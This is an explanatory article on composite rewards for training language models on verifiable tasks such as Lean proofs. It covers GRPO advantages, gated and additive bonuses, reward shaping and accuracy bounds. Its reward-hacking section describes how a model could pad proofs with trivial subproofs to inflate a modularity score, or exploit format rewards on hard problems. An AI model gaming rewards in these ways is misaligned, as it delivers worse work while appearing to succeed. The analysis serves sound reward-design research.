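# Composite rewards for verifiable tasks: correctness, proof quality and reward hacking

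## What is a composite reward, and how does a model learn from one?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure assigns the output a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. For some tasks, an ordinary program can do the scoring, such as a proof checker for formal proofs, unit tests for code, or an answer matcher for problems with a known result. Researchers call these tasks verifiable, and they call the program that accepts or rejects a finished output the verifier. The simplest reward for a verifiable task is binary, with 1 for an output the verifier accepts and 0 for one it rejects.

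A composite reward combines this correctness reward with one or more secondary terms that reward something else, such as brevity, speed or a particular format. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, learned from a reward with two parts. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), one part assessed whether the answer was correct, and the other checked that the model had put its thinking between two prescribed tags. The model reasoned well, but DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its text was hard to read and switched between languages. The company added a term for language consistency when it trained the successor model. Other designers have also added terms because training on correctness worked but the correct outputs had some other fault.

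### Two proofs of the same theorem

Formal proofs show the problem clearly, because "correct" has an exact meaning there and leaves a lot out. In one school algebra exercise from miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems in formal notation, three real numbers satisfy 3a + b + c = −3, a + 3b + c = 9 and a + b + 3c = 19, and the task is to show that abc = −56. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives two proofs of it in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

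The long proof, which came from a model called Goedel-Prover-V2, has nearly thirty steps. It subtracts the first equation from the second to get b = a + 6, and from the third to get c = a + 11. It then substitutes both results, finds a = −4, works out b = 2 and c = 7, and multiplies. The short proof came from a 7-billion-parameter model that Gu and colleagues trained to simplify proofs. It has three lines:

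```
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

Each step in these proofs is a tactic, which the Lean language reference defines as a program that modifies a proof state. A proof state lists the goals still to prove and the assumptions available for each. A tactic either fails or replaces a goal with zero or more subgoals, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Tactics differ greatly in power. `rw` swaps one expression for an equal one. `linarith` searches for a way to derive the goal from linear equations and inequalities, and `nlinarith` extends the search to products. The short proof states only that a = −4, substitutes that value, and leaves the rest to the automated search.

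As the tactics run, they build a proof term, a full record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic. A small program called the kernel then checks the term, so a faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted. The kernel accepts both proofs of the algebra exercise, and logically there is "no technical reason to prefer one proof term over another", according to the reference. A binary reward is therefore 1 for each, and training on it doesn't push the model toward either one.

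Models that learn from correctness alone do come to write needlessly long proofs. Gu and colleagues cite a proof by the system Seed-Prover of the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It runs to 4,357 lines, sixteen times the length of the informal proof. Lean's compiler flags some unnecessary steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover*, noticed these warnings while training a prover but ignored them because the proofs passed. Bourigault (2026), in *LeanPolish*, measured how much a purely mechanical clean-up could remove by deleting unused facts and replacing clumsy steps with shorter ones. One pass removed 19.7% of the tokens (words and symbols) in Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs, and repeated passes removed 27.5%. On a sample of mathlib, Lean's main human-written library, the clean-up removed 0.27%. Training does not explain the whole gap,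 since competition exercises and library lemmas are different material, but subject matter alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

### What "proof quality" can mean

Length is the easiest quality to measure, and researchers measure it in different ways. *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) counts tactics. Gu and colleagues count tokens with a tokenizer made for Lean, which ignores comments and line breaks and does not penalise long names. By their count, the two algebra proofs are 214 and 11 tokens long.

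Checking time is another candidate, measured either in seconds or in "heartbeats", Lean's repeatable count of computing work. Shorter proofs often check faster, but not always. *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample, a theorem about four whole numbers whose product is 8 factorial. The short proof shows that one of the numbers is at most 525, tries every value, and runs Lean's most computationally demanding tactics on hundreds of cases. An alternative of more than 130 lines, which does the arithmetic explicitly, compiles over twenty times faster. Gu and colleagues found that shortening sped up 114 of 194 miniF2F proofs by more than 10% but made some others much slower. When they selected for heartbeats instead, 138 proofs sped up by more than 10% and none became much slower, though the proofs were not quite as short.

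A proof can also rely too heavily on automation or contain statements that contribute nothing. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared the proof terms in 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with those in mathlib. The AI-written terms were longer, mostly because the proofs called more automation. Many also contained intermediate claims that contributed nothing, and 40% of the AI-written proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. The AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving from proving a repeated piece once and referring back to it, compared with 73% in mathlib. Among proofs that call no automation, the gap narrows to 55% against 86%, so it comes partly from the automated tactics and partly from how the models build an argument. Aryal measured terms rather than text, which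 matters for reward design because a one-word tactic can produce a very large term.

Ahuja and colleagues add two structural measures: the number of outside lemmas named in a proof, where fewer is better, and modularity, the number of independent subproofs, where more is better. Modularity directly conflicts with brevity, since every subproof needs at least one more tactic to introduce it.

Many designers ultimately want readability, but nobody has a formula for it. Ahuja and colleagues call all three of their measures proxies and say that they do not establish what a human maintainer would prefer. Bourigault does not claim that the trimmed proofs are easier to read, and added a filter that keeps steps in which the proof's author named a particular lemma, even where a more general tactic would be shorter. For example, a student would learn how to solve the algebra exercise from the long proof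 but would learn very little from the short one.

### Sample, check, adjust

During training, the model receives a prompt, such as a theorem to prove, and generates several attempts. The verifier checks each one. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The process repeats with the updated model and the next prompts.

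To state this exactly, treat the model as a policy, a probability distribution over outputs. Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives output y to prompt x. Training tries to raise the expected reward J(θ), the average reward over outputs that the model would generate. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters so that J rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

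The factor ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the change in the parameters that makes output y more likely. The factor A(x, y) is the advantage, which is the reward of y minus a baseline such as the average reward for that prompt. For each sampled output, the update moves the parameters to make that output more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below, in proportion to the difference. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average direction.

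The reward enters the formula only as a multiplier, so nobody has to differentiate through Lean or a test suite. Any number that a program can compute will serve, which makes it easy to add terms to a composite reward. A language model generates text token by token, but when the finished output gets a single reward, every token in it gets the same advantage, as Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) note in *Goldilocks RL*. Training therefore reinforces a pointless step in a correct proof as much as the decisive one, which probably helps explain why bloat survives training on correctness.

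### The GRPO advantage

Many of the experiments on verifiable tasks use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which takes its baseline from the samples themselves. For each prompt the model generates a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, and the advantage of output i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation.

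Suppose a model makes six attempts at a theorem and Lean accepts three, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each accepted proof gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

If Lean accepts only one of the six, the mean falls to 1/6 and the standard deviation to about 0.37. The success then has an advantage of about +2.24 and each failure about −0.45. A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer, which is sensible on hard problems.

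Now suppose that Lean accepts all six. The mean is 1 and every deviation from it is zero, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too; implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator or discard the group.) Six failures give the same result. Under a binary reward, then, a uniform group teaches the model nothing. If the model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, a group of G attempts is uniform with probability

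$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For six attempts this is about 3% when p is one half, and 53% when p is 0.9 or 0.1. Larger groups reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) trained a Lean prover with 32 attempts per theorem. If the model proves a theorem once in a hundred tries, all 32 attempts still fail 72% of the time. Groups without mixed results waste a lot of training in practice. When Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small network to pick out questions likely to produce mixed groups, five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28% to 64% fewer steps on a large set of mathematics problems.

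Most versions of GRPO limit how much one update can change an output's probability, and some also penalize differences from the starting model. Gu and colleagues subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, which affects how much influence small differences in reward have.

### Two ways to add a term

Let c stand for correctness, 1 or 0. Let q be a quality score between 0 and 1, with higher values better, and let λ be a positive weight that sets how much quality counts. The two basic composite rewards are

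$$r_{\text{additive}} = c + \lambda q \qquad\qquad r_{\text{gated}} = c + \lambda\, c\, q$$

The additive form rewards quality whether or not the output is correct. The gated form multiplies the quality term by c, so an incorrect output gets no reward. If q measures brevity and λ = 0.5, four typical outputs would score as follows.

| Output | c | q | Additive | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
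| Correct, long | 1 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Incorrect, short | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Incorrect, long | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |

The gated and additive forms give the same rewards to correct outputs but different rewards to incorrect ones. When all six attempts fail, the gated rewards are all zero, so the model doesn't change, whereas the additive rewards differ and the update favours the shortest failures. When all six succeed, both forms produce an update where a binary reward would produce none, and some correct outputs score below the group mean.

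Gu and colleagues used a gated reward to train a model to shorten proofs. The model receives a valid proof of length |x| and writes a new one of length |y|. If the new proof is valid and no longer than the old one, the reward is the fraction saved, (|x| − |y|)/|x|; otherwise, it is 0. Cutting the algebra proof from 214 tokens to 11 would earn about 0.95. The reward has no separate term for correctness because the model starts with a correct proof. A valid rewrite that saves nothing therefore gets 0, the same as an invalid one.

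He and colleagues gated a term unrelated to proof quality. They wanted their prover to keep finding unusual solutions, so they multiplied the reward for each correct proof by a factor that depends on how likely the model was to write it. The factor rises from 0.75 for the most likely output in the group to nearly 1 for the least likely. Incorrect proofs still get a reward of 0. Before applying the factor, they dropped every group whose proofs were all correct or all incorrect, so that the extra term could never cause an update on its own.

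### Progress and preference

Secondary terms serve two different purposes. A progress term rewards getting closer to a solution the model has not yet reached, such as by passing seven of ten unit tests or proving two of three lemmas. It provides a signal when every attempt gets a binary reward of zero. A preference term ranks solutions by qualities the designer prefers, such as how fast a proof checks. It is useful only once the model has found solutions to rank.

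For proofs, Ahuja and colleagues write the preference as a constrained problem of finding the best-scoring proof among those that Lean accepts. Gu and colleagues set up their problem the same way. A failed proof is not a candidate in this formulation, so brevity cannot make up for failure. A weighted sum such as c + λq instead trades correctness against quality at a rate set by λ.

Gating a reward term on correctness suits a preference such as elegance, because an elegant proof that fails to prove its claim has no value. Gating defeats the purpose of a progress term, because the model would then receive that reward only after solving the problem, when it no longer needs the help.

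Some reward terms both favour certain solutions over others and guide the model towards a solution. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a term in AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, which builds proofs tactic by tactic. AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic it applies until the proof is complete, so the total favours short proofs. Where a proof splits into separate subgoals, only the longest branch counts. The system also learns to predict the total from any intermediate position. This prediction estimates how much of the proof remains, and the search uses it to decide where to look next. DeepSeek's format term fits neither description well, since a reply can have correctly ordered tags and still be far from the answer.

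### Reward hacking

Any measurable stand-in for quality leaves room for reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. Suppose a designer wants well-organised proofs and rewards modularity by counting subproofs. A model could open every proof with twenty lines that each establish 1 = 1. Lean would correctly accept the result, because the theorem still follows, and the count would go up by twenty, but the proof would be worse. This hack exploits only the secondary term of the reward, the subproof count, and does not require an error in the verifier.

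Ahuja and colleagues anticipated this, and their modularity score counts only subproofs that pass checks against trivial and duplicate goals. They say the checks reduce such artefacts but do not catch every questionable split. They also point out a gap in their count of named lemmas. A proof that calls an automated tactic such as `simp` may use many library facts without naming any, so the score can improve while the proof depends on just as many facts as before. Models can also game scores that come from a trained neural network instead of a rule. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this is why DeepSeek did not use such scores to train R1-Zero.

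## When does an added term change which behaviour is best?

The best policy under a given reward is the one with the highest expected reward, whether or not training finds it. With a binary correctness reward, that is the most accurate policy the model can achieve. A secondary term may change which policy is best, and a designer can often work out whether it does before training, using the reward formula and a rough idea of what the model can do.

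This problem predates language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning system for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the mistake to a short path where each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 points for every forward move, stepping forward and then back earns a net 1 point, so repeating this forever earns more than finishing.

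### Potential-based shaping

The slides explain a paper by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which identified a kind of bonus that avoids the trap. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. Moving from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

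where γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and nearly all training uses γ = 1, according to the survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. On Klassen's path, a potential that rises by 3 at each place pays 3 for a step forward and takes 3 for a step back. The round trip costs 2 points, exactly as it did without the bonus.

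The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. With γ = 1, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\left[\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\right] = \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The final potential can favour one attempt at a prompt over another, but the starting potential Φ(s₀) can't, because it is the same for every attempt. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ = 1, shaping makes the ending with no reward score 1,000 against 110. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops fixes this, because every policy's expected reward then shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. *Automating Potential-based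 Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that this holds even if the potentials are bad guesses.

Suppose a proof needs three lemmas, and the potential is 0.2 for each lemma proved so far. An attempt that proves two lemmas and then gives up earns 0.2 twice and loses 0.4 when it stops. A complete proof earns 0.6 along the way, loses 0.6 at the end, and keeps the 1 point for correctness. The bonus moves some of the reward earlier without changing any attempt's total.

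Potential-based shaping has no effect on GRPO with one reward per output, because the shaped totals in a group all differ from the original ones by the same constant, which disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. Shaping can only help an algorithm that credits steps separately. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which rewards individual tactics, treats shaping theory as a "normative model" and claims no formal guarantee from it.

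### Why a brevity bonus is different

The long and short proofs of the algebra exercise start from the same prompt, so if final potentials are zero, any potential-based term adds the same total to both. A brevity bonus adds more to the short proof, so it cannot be potential-based. A small per-token penalty isn't neutral either. It acts like a potential that falls as the text grows, and making it neutral would require adding the whole penalty back at the end.

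A preference term, such as one that rewards brevity, has no effect unless it changes the ranking of correct proofs. A progress term can help training without changing which solution is best.

The literature often blurs this distinction. Yang and colleagues list length and format rewards under "reward shaping", which they describe as influencing a model without substantially altering the optimal policy. The 1999 theorem does not guarantee this for those rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) is more careful about its own heuristic bonuses, noting that awarding a milestone bonus only once prevents endless collecting but can still change which course of action scores highest.

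Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer has further knowledge of the task. A brevity bonus, for example, is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in general, but it could still do so on a particular task.

### When can two rewards disagree?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied a stricter requirement, that raising one reward should never lower another. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

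$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

One example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking, though it sometimes gives equal scores to results the owner values differently. A reward for cleaning only the attic does reverse the ranking, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

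The robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If a policy can instead choose each action with any probability, even such partly matching rewards are no longer safe. Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The result still holds if we consider only policies close to the best or only nearly deterministic ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem in a way that makes the reason easier to see. If neither reward is constant and the two rank some policies differently, then some policy can be changed slightly to raise one reward and lower the other, and the policies before and after that change are a hackable pair.

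A gated reward with λ = 0.5 can favour a less accurate model. Suppose a short correct proof earns 1.45 and a long correct proof earns 1.10. A model that always writes the long proof is 100% accurate and earns 1.10. A model that writes the short proof 90% of the time and fails otherwise earns 1.305 on average. Any term that gives two correct outputs different rewards allows such a reversal, as long as the model can also fail.

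But a third model, which always writes the short proof, scores highest on both accuracy and composite reward. Two rewards can therefore be hackable and still have the same best policy, which limits what the theorem implies about a real design. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hackability doesn't guarantee hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a useful one needs a threshold for how far the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking.

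The theorem has an exception for finite sets of policies, where useful unhackable pairs do exist, apart from a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* identified. In a composite reward over such a set, the added term only breaks ties if λ is small enough. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and training uses 10,000 equally weighted prompts. If two such models differ in accuracy, they differ by at least one prompt, or 0.0001, so with any λ below 0.0001 the more accurate model always gets the higher reward. This guarantee disappears once the model samples its answers at random, as language models do in training.

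### Gating and the less accurate strategy

Many designers see gating as the solution. *HMPO* (2026) presents a method for shortening a model's reasoning that multiplies a correctness score by a length score, and calls the result a "strict correctness-first, length-second hierarchy". According to *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), gating "prevents models from optimizing length at the expense of accuracy".

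The basic gated reward, c + λcq, ranks every correct output above every incorrect one, because correct outputs earn at least 1 and incorrect ones earn 0. But a model can't simply choose to produce a correct proof. It uses an approach that succeeds some of the time, so its expected reward depends on both how often the approach succeeds and how good the correct proofs are.

Suppose strategy A writes out every step of a proof. It succeeds 80% of the time, and its correct proofs have an average quality of 0.2. Strategy B leaves most of the work to automated tactics, succeeds 70% of the time and has an average quality of 0.9. With λ = 0.3, the gated rewards are

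$$J_A = 0.8\,(1 + 0.3 \times 0.2) = 0.848 \qquad J_B = 0.7\,(1 + 0.3 \times 0.9) = 0.889$$

The less accurate strategy earns more reward, even though incorrect proofs earn none. The two strategies are equal when 0.8 + 0.16λ = 0.7 + 0.63λ, or λ ≈ 0.21, and B earns more than A only above that weight. Mixing them doesn't help, since a mixture's reward falls between the two.

The example has a threshold because A and B are far apart. If the model can adjust its length gradually, there may be no weight small enough to leave the best behaviour unchanged. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) considers a fixed penalty per token when accuracy rises with length and then levels off. The reward is highest at the length where the expected accuracy gained from one more token equals the penalty for that token. Accuracy is still rising at that length, so the model stops before reaching maximum accuracy. Gating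 the penalty changes how much accuracy is traded for a shorter response, but the same argument applies.

### How much accuracy can a gated term cost?

There is a limit to the damage. Write a for a policy's accuracy and q̄ for the average quality of its correct outputs, so that its expected gated reward is J = a(1 + λq̄). Since q̄ lies between 0 and 1,

$$a \;\le\; J \;\le\; (1+\lambda)\,a$$

Let a_max be the highest accuracy that any available policy attains. That policy earns at least a_max, so the policy with the best composite reward must earn at least as much. Its reward is also at most (1 + λ) times its own accuracy, a_best. Therefore

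$$a_{\text{best}} \;\ge\; \frac{a_{\max}}{1+\lambda}$$

The best policy keeps at least 91% of the attainable accuracy when λ = 0.1, at least 77% when λ = 0.3 and at least 50% when λ = 1. In the worst case, the most accurate policy writes proofs of quality 0 and its rival writes proofs of quality 1. The loss is smaller in the example above, where B keeps 87.5% of A's accuracy.

More generally, the guaranteed share is the smallest reward a correct output can earn divided by the largest. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) uses a reward of 1 − αf for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, where f runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for answers that are long compared with the model's other correct answers to the same problem. The guaranteed share is 1 − α, or 60% at the paper's largest setting of α = 0.4. The share is 0 for a pure product such as the reward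 in *HMPO*, which gives 0 to correct answers that exceed a length budget. If the only proof of a theorem is over budget, finding it earns no more than failing. Such cases may be uncommon because the budget adapts during training, but their possibility makes it odd to call this reward a hierarchy with correctness first.

The bound applies to average accuracy over all prompts. A loss of 20% could mean a slightly higher failure rate everywhere, or failure on every problem in the hardest fifth, if those are the ones that need long solutions.

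Real losses can be much smaller than the bound allows. With α = 0.1, Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model used about 2,800 tokens per problem instead of 4,000 on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, and lost 1% in accuracy. With α = 0.2, it went from 14,000 tokens to 9,000 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder competition, and lost 2%. With α = 0.4, it lost more, which Arora and Zanette attribute to how quickly its answers shrank. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so the best policy under each reward could be more or less accurate than the model trained with it.

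### When wrong answers also earn the bonus

The additive form has a weaker guarantee. The table compares A and B at λ = 0.3 with a third strategy, stopping immediately and submitting an empty proof. It assumes that a strategy's failures have the same quality score as its successes.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Quality | Gated reward | Additive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: write out every step | 80% | 0.2 | 0.848 | 0.86 |
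| B: rely on automation | 70% | 0.9 | 0.889 | 0.97 |
| Stop immediately | 0% | 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 |

B now overtakes A at a weight of about 0.14 instead of 0.21, because B's failures earn more than A's. Stopping immediately with an empty proof still earns the least here, but it would earn the most on a harder theorem. If A succeeded only 10% of the time, again with a quality of 0.2, its additive reward would be 0.16, compared with 0.30 for the empty proof. Under the gated form, stopping earns nothing, so any attempt with some chance of success earns more.

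The same reasoning as before gives a bound of a_best ≥ a_max − λ for the additive form. The possible loss is a fixed number of percentage points rather than a share of the attainable accuracy, so with a weight of 0.3, the bound guarantees nothing on prompts the model could solve less than 30% of the time. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that when wrong answers can also earn a reward for correct formatting, the model tends to exploit that reward on problems that are hard to solve but easy to format.

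Some designers have chosen multiplication for this reason. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for a model that transcribes pages. When an output is too short, the reward multiplies several of its scores by a factor that can fall to 0.3. The designers decided against subtracting a penalty because an empty output could then score higher than one containing half the page.

### When accuracy and quality do not conflict

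If one policy has both the highest attainable accuracy and the highest attainable quality among its correct outputs, it is best under the gated reward at every λ. The simplest case is a set of prompts that the model can always solve at high quality.

Arora and Zanette proved a version of this for their length reward, under the heading "Accuracy is Preserved". They assume that every prompt has at least one correct response in a fixed list, and that the model can assign any probabilities to that list, independently for each prompt. The best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring correct responses, so it is 100% accurate. It doesn't have to choose between A and B, because it can produce a short proof that works.

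These assumptions remove the uncertainty that caused the trouble and most of the need for a gate. Even with the basic additive reward, if λ is below 1, a correct response earns at least 1 and an incorrect one earns less, so the best policy is again 100% accurate. But a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt and cannot predict with certainty which short proof of a new theorem will work. The proposition also applies only to the best policy, and *Think Twice* (2026) shows that individual updates under a gated length reward can still make correct answers less likely.

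Shorter answers are sometimes more accurate. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with length penalties of different strengths. In many settings, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best penalised version of a 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Long reasoning made the model's most common answer right more often, but individual attempts varied more.

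If a shorter policy is more accurate, it already scores higher under the binary reward, but training on correctness alone had not produced it. The penalty helped the model reach that policy without improving the goal. Past the peak, further shortening lowers accuracy again.

A designer can also encourage brevity without adding a term. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) gives the model several problems and one token budget for all of them, and the reward is the fraction it answers correctly. Wasted words lower the reward only when they leave no room for another answer, and extra reasoning that solves a problem still raises it. The best policy is the most accurate one under that budget, which may not be the most accurate one without it.

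### When a loss of accuracy is acceptable

A designer may be happy to accept some loss of accuracy, though any loss has so far counted as damage here. Arora and Zanette wanted models that cost less to run, and included a setting, α, for choosing how much accuracy to give up. A company that answers millions of easy questions may well accept a 1% loss of accuracy to cut its running costs by 30%.

The case is stronger when a verifier is also available after training. If Lean rejects a proof, the user can ask for another. Assuming independent attempts, strategy B succeeds at least once in two tries 91% of the time, which is better than one try with A. If B's proofs are less than half as long as A's, the two attempts together are also shorter than A's one. Protecting accuracy per attempt is therefore the wrong goal when the user can check and retry. The case is even clearer for Gu and colleagues'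 proof shortener, because a failed rewrite leaves the user with the valid proof they started with. A shortener that saves 90% of the length half the time earns an expected reward of 0.45, compared with 0.40 for one that always saves 40%, and it will probably be more useful over several attempts too.

None of this applies when a wrong answer goes straight to someone who cannot check it. λ also still has to be chosen carefully, because it determines how much accuracy the reward trades for quality. At λ = 0.3, raising quality from 0.2 to 0.9 offsets a fall in accuracy from 80% to about 67%. A designer who would refuse that trade should use a smaller weight.

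## What does it mean for an added term to push the gradient the wrong way?

Some training steps can lower accuracy even when the policy that maximizes the reward is perfectly accurate. One calculation shows whether an added term has this effect at a given point in training.

### The inner-product test

Let g_c be the policy gradient of expected correctness and g_q that of the secondary term. Training on c + λq moves the parameters a small distance η along g_c + λg_q, and accuracy changes by approximately

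$$\eta\; g_c \cdot (g_c + \lambda g_q) \;=\; \eta\left(\lVert g_c\rVert^2 + \lambda\, g_c\cdot g_q\right)$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they oppose each other. Since ‖g_c‖² is never negative, accuracy falls only if g_c · g_q is negative and λ is large enough:

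$$\lambda \;>\; \frac{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}{-\,g_c\cdot g_q}$$

Above this threshold, the gradient is misaligned, meaning the update raises the composite reward while lowering expected correctness. Below it, a conflicting term makes accuracy rise more slowly but doesn't make it fall.

A secondary gradient can reverse the update only if, after weighting, it is longer than the correctness gradient g_c, even when it points in exactly the opposite direction. The risk is therefore highest when g_c is short, which happens when the model succeeds on almost all or almost none of its attempts at a prompt.

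### A model with three outputs

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt and has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each. The softmax rule makes each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. The gradient's entry for each logit is then the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

The model currently writes a short wrong proof 60% of the time, a long correct proof 30% of the time and a short correct proof 10% of the time. The quality score q is 1 for short proofs and 0 for long ones.

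| Output | Probability | g_c | g_q | Gradient of cq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, wrong | 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| Long, correct | 0.3 | 0.18 | −0.21 | −0.03 |
| Short, correct | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The inner product of g_c and g_q is −0.0432 − 0.0378 + 0.0018 = −0.0792, and ‖g_c‖² is 0.0936. Accuracy therefore falls once λ exceeds 0.0936/0.0792, or about 1.18. At λ = 1.5, a step of size 0.1 lowers accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point.

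The short correct proof gets the highest reward at every λ, so a policy that maximized the reward would write short correct proofs. The update pushes the wrong way because six out of seven short proofs the model currently writes are wrong, so a bonus for brevity mostly reinforces wrong proofs.

Gating removes the problem here. The last column of the table gives the gradient of the gated term cq. Its inner product with g_c is positive (+0.0144), so the gated bonus raises accuracy at any weight.

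### Why gating is not a guarantee

Suppose the model has improved, and the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.85 and 0.05. The inner product of g_c with the gated gradient is about −0.0029, so even a bonus that only correct proofs can earn now works against correctness.

The short wrong proof and the long correct proof earn no bonus, so both fall below the average bonus by the same amount. But the long correct proof is 8.5 times as common, so its logit falls 8.5 times as far. The probability it loses goes partly to the short correct proof and partly to the wrong one.

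In this case accuracy falls only if λ exceeds about 5, and few designers would use a weight that large. But the threshold drops as the model becomes more accurate, because the correctness gradient shrinks.

| Probabilities (short wrong, long correct, short correct) | Accuracy | Accuracy falls if additive λ exceeds | Accuracy falls if gated λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 40% | 1.18 | never |
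| 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 90% | 0.84 | 5.2 |
| 0.02, 0.90, 0.08 | 98% | 0.38 | 0.62 |

A gated weight of 1 is safe for the model with 90% accuracy and harmful for the one with 98%. The harm is temporary in this example, because if training continued with exact gradients, the short correct proof would eventually become the dominant output and accuracy would approach 100%.

The result also depends on how a gradient step changes the output probabilities. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) analyses a gated term, meaning a bonus paid only to correct answers, and assumes that each answer's log-probability changes in proportion to its advantage. Accuracy then changes in proportion to the covariance between correctness and reward. For a gated term, this covariance is the average bonus multiplied by the error rate, which is never negative, so the term cannot lower accuracy under this assumption.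 The counterexample works because an ordinary gradient step moves the logits of common outputs further than those of rare ones. Neither rule describes a language model exactly, because it has no separate logit for each output.

### DRPO and the correct answer with a negative advantage

*DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to GRPO's advantages. *MulFeRL* (2026) shows that with a binary reward, the update for a mixed group points from the average incorrect answer towards the average correct one. A length penalty can break this pattern by pushing a long correct answer's reward below the group mean.

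Li and colleagues give the example of a group of six answers. The three correct ones, with 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, receive rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 after the penalty. The three incorrect ones receive 0. The group mean is 0.255, so the correct 4,000-token answer gets an advantage of −0.17, whereas its advantage under the binary reward was 1. They call this the root cause of the accuracy loss in models that learn to reason briefly.

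The advantage of −0.17 is calculated with the sample standard deviation, and the advantage of 1 with the population standard deviation. With the sample version throughout, the advantage falls from 0.91 to −0.17, and with the population version it falls from 1 to −0.18, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the argument.

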